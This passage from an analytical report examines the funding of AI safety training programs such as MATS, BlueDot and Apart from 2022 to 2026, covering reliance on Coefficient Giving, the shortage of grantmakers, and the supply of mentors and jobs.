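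Leaf and Non-Trivial may have partnered because both had been short of money, they recruited similar teenagers, and Non-Trivial's founder was moving to an advisory role. Leaf entered the merger in a stronger position than its earlier appeal would suggest. In summer 2025 it ran the same five-week course as the year before for about twice as many students, at half the net cost to its funders, and reported similar student feedback. By then it had also become an American charity and had money from Carina Initiatives for another year of courses.

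### How the survivors differ

Two of the twelve programs in the table closed, but the failure rate across the field was probably higher, because failed programs leave fewer records. Programs that are still running publish their cohort sizes to attract applicants and donors, while those that close may leave only a short forum post or an old website. Projects that never received a first grant leave even less. Many of the twelve have detailed records only because they were large enough for a major grant or well known enough to ask for help in public.

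Location makes some difference. MATS works in Berkeley and London, and BlueDot has most of its staff in San Francisco and London. In these cities a program can meet funders and find mentors, and Kran blamed some of Apart's trouble on its lack of contacts there. But BlueDot announced its expansion to San Francisco in the same year it raised $25 million, so its location may be partly a result of its success. WhiteBox survived in Manila at a much lower cost, but its grants were too small for rapid growth.

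Selective programs didn't do consistently better than open ones. MATS, which accepted about 15 percent of applicants in summer 2023, grew, but so did BlueDot, which trains thousands of people a year. Apart's hackathons are open to anyone and nearly caused it to close, while Arkose approached a highly qualified group and did close. Funders may care less about selectivity than about whether they can see where participants end up. MATS can report that 75 percent of the people who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, while Arkose had immediate feedback from half of its participants.

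Programs with more donors weren't necessarily stronger. About 96 percent of MATS's donations in 2025 came from Good Ventures and other donors advised by Open Philanthropy. SFF gave it $289,000, and its income through Manifund had fallen from $190,000 in 2023 to $10,400. AI Safety Camp had a wider range of donors relative to its size but was in danger of closing every winter. Several small donors can keep a program running when a large one stops giving, but they rarely give enough for it to expand.

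Support from Open Philanthropy is the clearest difference between the programs that grew quickly and the rest. Its grants may not have caused their success, because it may have been good at choosing programs that were already doing well, as BlueDot was in 2024. But no other funder on record was giving a single training program $5 million or more a year, so a program that Open Philanthropy turned down had little chance of growing to the size of MATS. A small grant wasn't enough, as Apart found. Losing Open Philanthropy's support didn't always force a program to close, since Non-Trivial, SPARC and FABRIC all had time to find other money.

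Growth has also made the largest programs more dependent on their main funders. MATS received about $880,000 from all its other donors in 2025. That would pay for about 21 fellows at $40,800 each, fewer than MATS had in summer 2022.

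## Was money short across AI safety, or only for training programs?

Arkose closed for lack of money in the same year that BlueDot raised $25 million. Total giving may not have kept up with the number of good applicants. Another possibility is that the money existed, but most of it came from one donor, was restricted to research or was held up by a shortage of grantmakers. Funders may also have thought that another entry program would add little because the field lacked mentors and jobs for its graduates. A general shortage fits 2023 and 2024 fairly well, but not 2025, when the largest funder more than doubled its commitments to AI safety.

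### Five years of funding

Nobody seems to have counted all five years the same way. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, using mostly funders' own databases. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers more funders from 2025 onwards but has to estimate some of their totals.

| Year | Total | What it counts |
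|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $32M | AI safety grants from the FTX Future Fund alone, February to August |
| 2023 | $80M | AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy ($46M), SFF ($30M) and LTFF ($4.3M) |
| 2024 | $111M | The same three funders ($81M), plus research grants from OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation and others |
| 2025 | about $566M | Giving by eight funders, with some overlap and some money for other causes |
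| 2026 | about $1.85B | What thirteen funders expected to give, with more overlap |

Much of the jump between 2024 and 2025 comes from the wider count. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is a better guide to growth because it covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in each year. Coefficient committed $168 million to these areas in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. McAleese counts only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, probably because he left out most fieldbuilding, so his total for that year is likely too low.

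None of these sources gives a figure for training. Open Philanthropy's known grants to MATS and BlueDot in 2024 come to about $11.5 million, or 7 percent of the $168 million. In 2025, MATS received about $20 million, BlueDot $25.6 million, and ERA, ARENA and three smaller programs about $4 million combined. The total is roughly $50 million, or 14 percent of the $351 million. Leaving out programs without a published grant can only lower both percentages, but counting BlueDot's three-year grant in a single year raises the second.

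Training's share of the total was at most roughly 57 percent. The technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a placement with the team. This leaves at most about $200 million for security and fieldbuilding together. Fieldbuilding also includes career advice, events and office space, so training's share was probably much nearer 14 percent.

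Training as a whole therefore wasn't losing out in 2025. But MATS and BlueDot received more than 90% of the known training money, so another program could easily have received none of the increase.

### More applicants for the same money

By McAleese's count, the three main remaining funders gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023 and $81 million in 2024, so their giving hardly grew. The FTX Future Fund's $32 million was two-fifths of their 2023 total.

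Demand grew quickly. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, about 15 percent a year later and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Given the size of its cohorts, applications must have risen from around 90 to 461 and then to roughly 2,300, while the number of fellows only tripled.

It is less clear how many of the extra applicants were good. A critic from Lightcone thought the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over several cohorts, and that half of the fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disagreed, citing rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements. Part of the dispute was about what makes a good fellow. MATS said its mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments, while the critic wanted people who cared about the danger and could think about strategy. The critic also argued that a falling acceptance rate proves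 little, because high pay at AI companies now leads more people to apply to MATS.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $19.86 million in its 2024 round, well over its planned budget. McAleese counted $13.2 million of that as AI safety. SFF's evaluators worked in separate tracks, including one on freedom with a budget of $1 million to $3 million, according to its *Application Announcement*.

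Research groups were short of money as well as training programs. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd named several groups that could have used more money. Two of them, SecureBio and Apollo Research, are research groups that got $250,000 each. Todd would have been happy to see SecureBio, which works on biological risks, get $1 million, and Apollo's budget was in the millions. SFF published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million, though Todd warned that the evaluators had put less effort into that list.

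The overspending is weaker evidence of a shortage, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often exceeds its estimates. In its second round of 2023, SFF estimated it would distribute $9 million to $21 million and later expected to distribute $21.29 million. In 2026, when money was far more plentiful, it estimated $14 million to $28 million and recommended $63.13 million. A donor who finds more good projects than expected may have set a cautious budget.

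By 2025 the general shortage had eased, but not for everyone. The public database of LTFF, the fund that had done most for individual newcomers, shows only $1.2 million in grants that year, down about four-fifths from $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Meanwhile, the field's largest funder doubled its commitments. Apart made its emergency appeal in mid-2025.

### One main donor

Todd estimated that more than half of the money came from Good Ventures. McAleese's figures support this estimate, since they show Open Philanthropy providing 57 percent of the 2024 total. On Manifund's wider count, Open Philanthropy's share in 2025 was about 72 percent.

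Open Philanthropy was trying to bring in other donors. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that other donors supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024. According to Coefficient Giving, the amount from other donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. Both figures cover all causes, including global health, so they don't show how much reached AI safety.

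Some of the newer sources also depend on Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving. He joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round in 2026, providing $29 million of the $63 million, and tentatively offered Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. A program that applies to Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons is therefore partly applying for his money each time. Three different sets of evaluators still review it, which helps if the obstacle was one grantmaker's opinion rather than Moskovitz's own preferences.

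About $23 million of McAleese's 2024 total, or a fifth, was also restricted to research. It came from the National Science Foundation, an OpenAI grant program and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund, none of which pays for the kind of training that Apart struggled to fund.

Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding groups like FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers. Berger largely agreed. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a pace he called too slow. He blamed both trouble hiring and disappointment with the results of earlier grants.

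*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists commitments from Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders, all secured during 2025. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start fellowships for at least 20 people a year. The announcement doesn't include the amount each funder promised or the amount already paid.

That is more than thirty times what Apart asked the public for that June. Coefficient Giving was also paying for the expansion of MATS and BlueDot, so it seems to have favoured established organisations that could use large grants, whether they did research or training. Because FAR.AI runs fellowships, some money for training is included in research grants, and a count of training programs would miss it.

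### Too few grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that donors hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but had hardly anyone to find and vet projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving also wrote in a hiring notice that spring, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding."

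Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He had also served as a temporary evaluator for SFF, which directs millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time investigation. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

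Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other donors, who had less to give. It might have useful plans that fell below Coefficient's funding bar. Or its needs might have grown since its last grant, and no one had been free to reassess it. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time devising projects and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

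Both of Coefficient's statements are job advertisements, so it had good reason to stress how much a new employee could do. Its later changes also suggest that procedure was part of the problem. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Coefficient had approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

A shortage of grantmakers would hurt small programs most. The average grant in Coefficient's 2025 records was about $1.8 million. AI Safety Camp's full budget of $300,000 would be 1 percent of what Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct in a year, but evaluating it properly might take as long as evaluating a much larger request. Todd similarly wrote that Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000.

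Grantmakers' lack of time explains slow answers and small grants better than it explains refusals. Open Philanthropy assessed AI Safety Camp before turning it down, and the funders that refused Arkose can't all have lacked the time to read its application.

Coefficient has since handed much of its small grantmaking to other organisations. BlueDot took over Coefficient's grants for career changes in September 2026. By November, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants, averaging about $7,200. BlueDot answers requests for its smallest grants in five days on average.

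Even so, small projects were still competing for very little money in 2026. A new platform, grantmaking.ai, ran a $1 million round that summer and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Its founders had warned in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that grantmakers lacked the capacity to handle smaller opportunities.

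### Mentors, jobs and experienced staff

By the winter of 2024–25, mentors' time was no longer the main limit at MATS, and MATS accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 program. SPAR offered more than 130 mentored projects in spring 2026, which it believed was the largest round any AI safety research fellowship had held. Excellent mentors may still be scarce, but a program with money could evidently find more people willing to mentor.

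The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Todd thought adding fellows at MATS and similar programs probably had diminishing returns, though he still considered it a reasonable use of money. Most MATS graduates were finding places in the field, but this is weaker evidence about the prospects of people leaving a short course or a hackathon, who have done far less research.

In September 2026, Coefficient thought the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. But it most wanted experienced people who could found organisations with grants of $200,000 to more than $200 million, or work as senior grantmakers. Muehlhauser said his team had successfully hired people straight out of university, but could take on only so many before it needed more managers. An introductory course can't turn a newcomer into a manager within a year, so a funder could believe that the field badly needs people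 and still see little value in another course.

There is also some evidence that entry programs remained valuable. In a Coefficient survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60 percent named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their career choice, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The survey left out people who attended a program and then did something else. It also can't show what one more program would add, since some respondents might have found another way in.

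In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of Coefficient's capacity-building team argued for more such work. One reader of the LessWrong version thought a coming wave of donations strengthened the argument, because the field would have plenty of money but too few good things to spend it on.

Coefficient's grants are better evidence than either argument. Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient, one of Coefficient's largest commitments to AI safety fieldbuilding. That averages $25 million a year, about 26 times what Apart sought in its 2025 appeal. Coefficient is unlikely to have made this grant if it thought the field had no room for more newcomers. More likely, funders refused some programs because they wanted more training but expected to get it more reliably by expanding the programs they already trusted.

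### Money paid and money expected

The 2026 total consists largely of plans. Coefficient Giving's part is fairly certain, since it committed $352 million in August alone, though a commitment can take years to pay out. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to publish a separate budget for training.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to assess. Manifund expected it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. By late September it had approved agreements worth over $750 million across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million.

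Other donors were expanding. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, had raised over $60 million in 2026 and aimed for about $100 million. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, set a $200 million target for 2026 but later removed it from its website and said only that it expected substantial growth.

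A small training program can't apply for most of this money. Six of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list take general applications, and together they expected to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Coefficient, which isn't one of the six, has an open call for training and mentorship programs and aims to decide within three months. Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation choose their own grantees.

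Many people expect the next large source of funding to be staff at AI companies, especially Anthropic. The founders of grantmaking.ai predicted billions of dollars in new money, partly from these employees, and EA Funds designed the Transformative AI Fund assuming that a lot of money would soon arrive. A former Coefficient grantmaker argued in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that donors give more readily when someone can vet projects for them, so hiring grantmakers might bring in some of this money sooner.

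Nobody seems to have published a total for what AI company staff have already given, and Coefficient Giving called the size and timing of any new wave of giving unclear. Earlier expectations of new funding are a reason for caution. Todd had mentioned the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as a new donor starting to make larger grants. The foundation at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have arrived.
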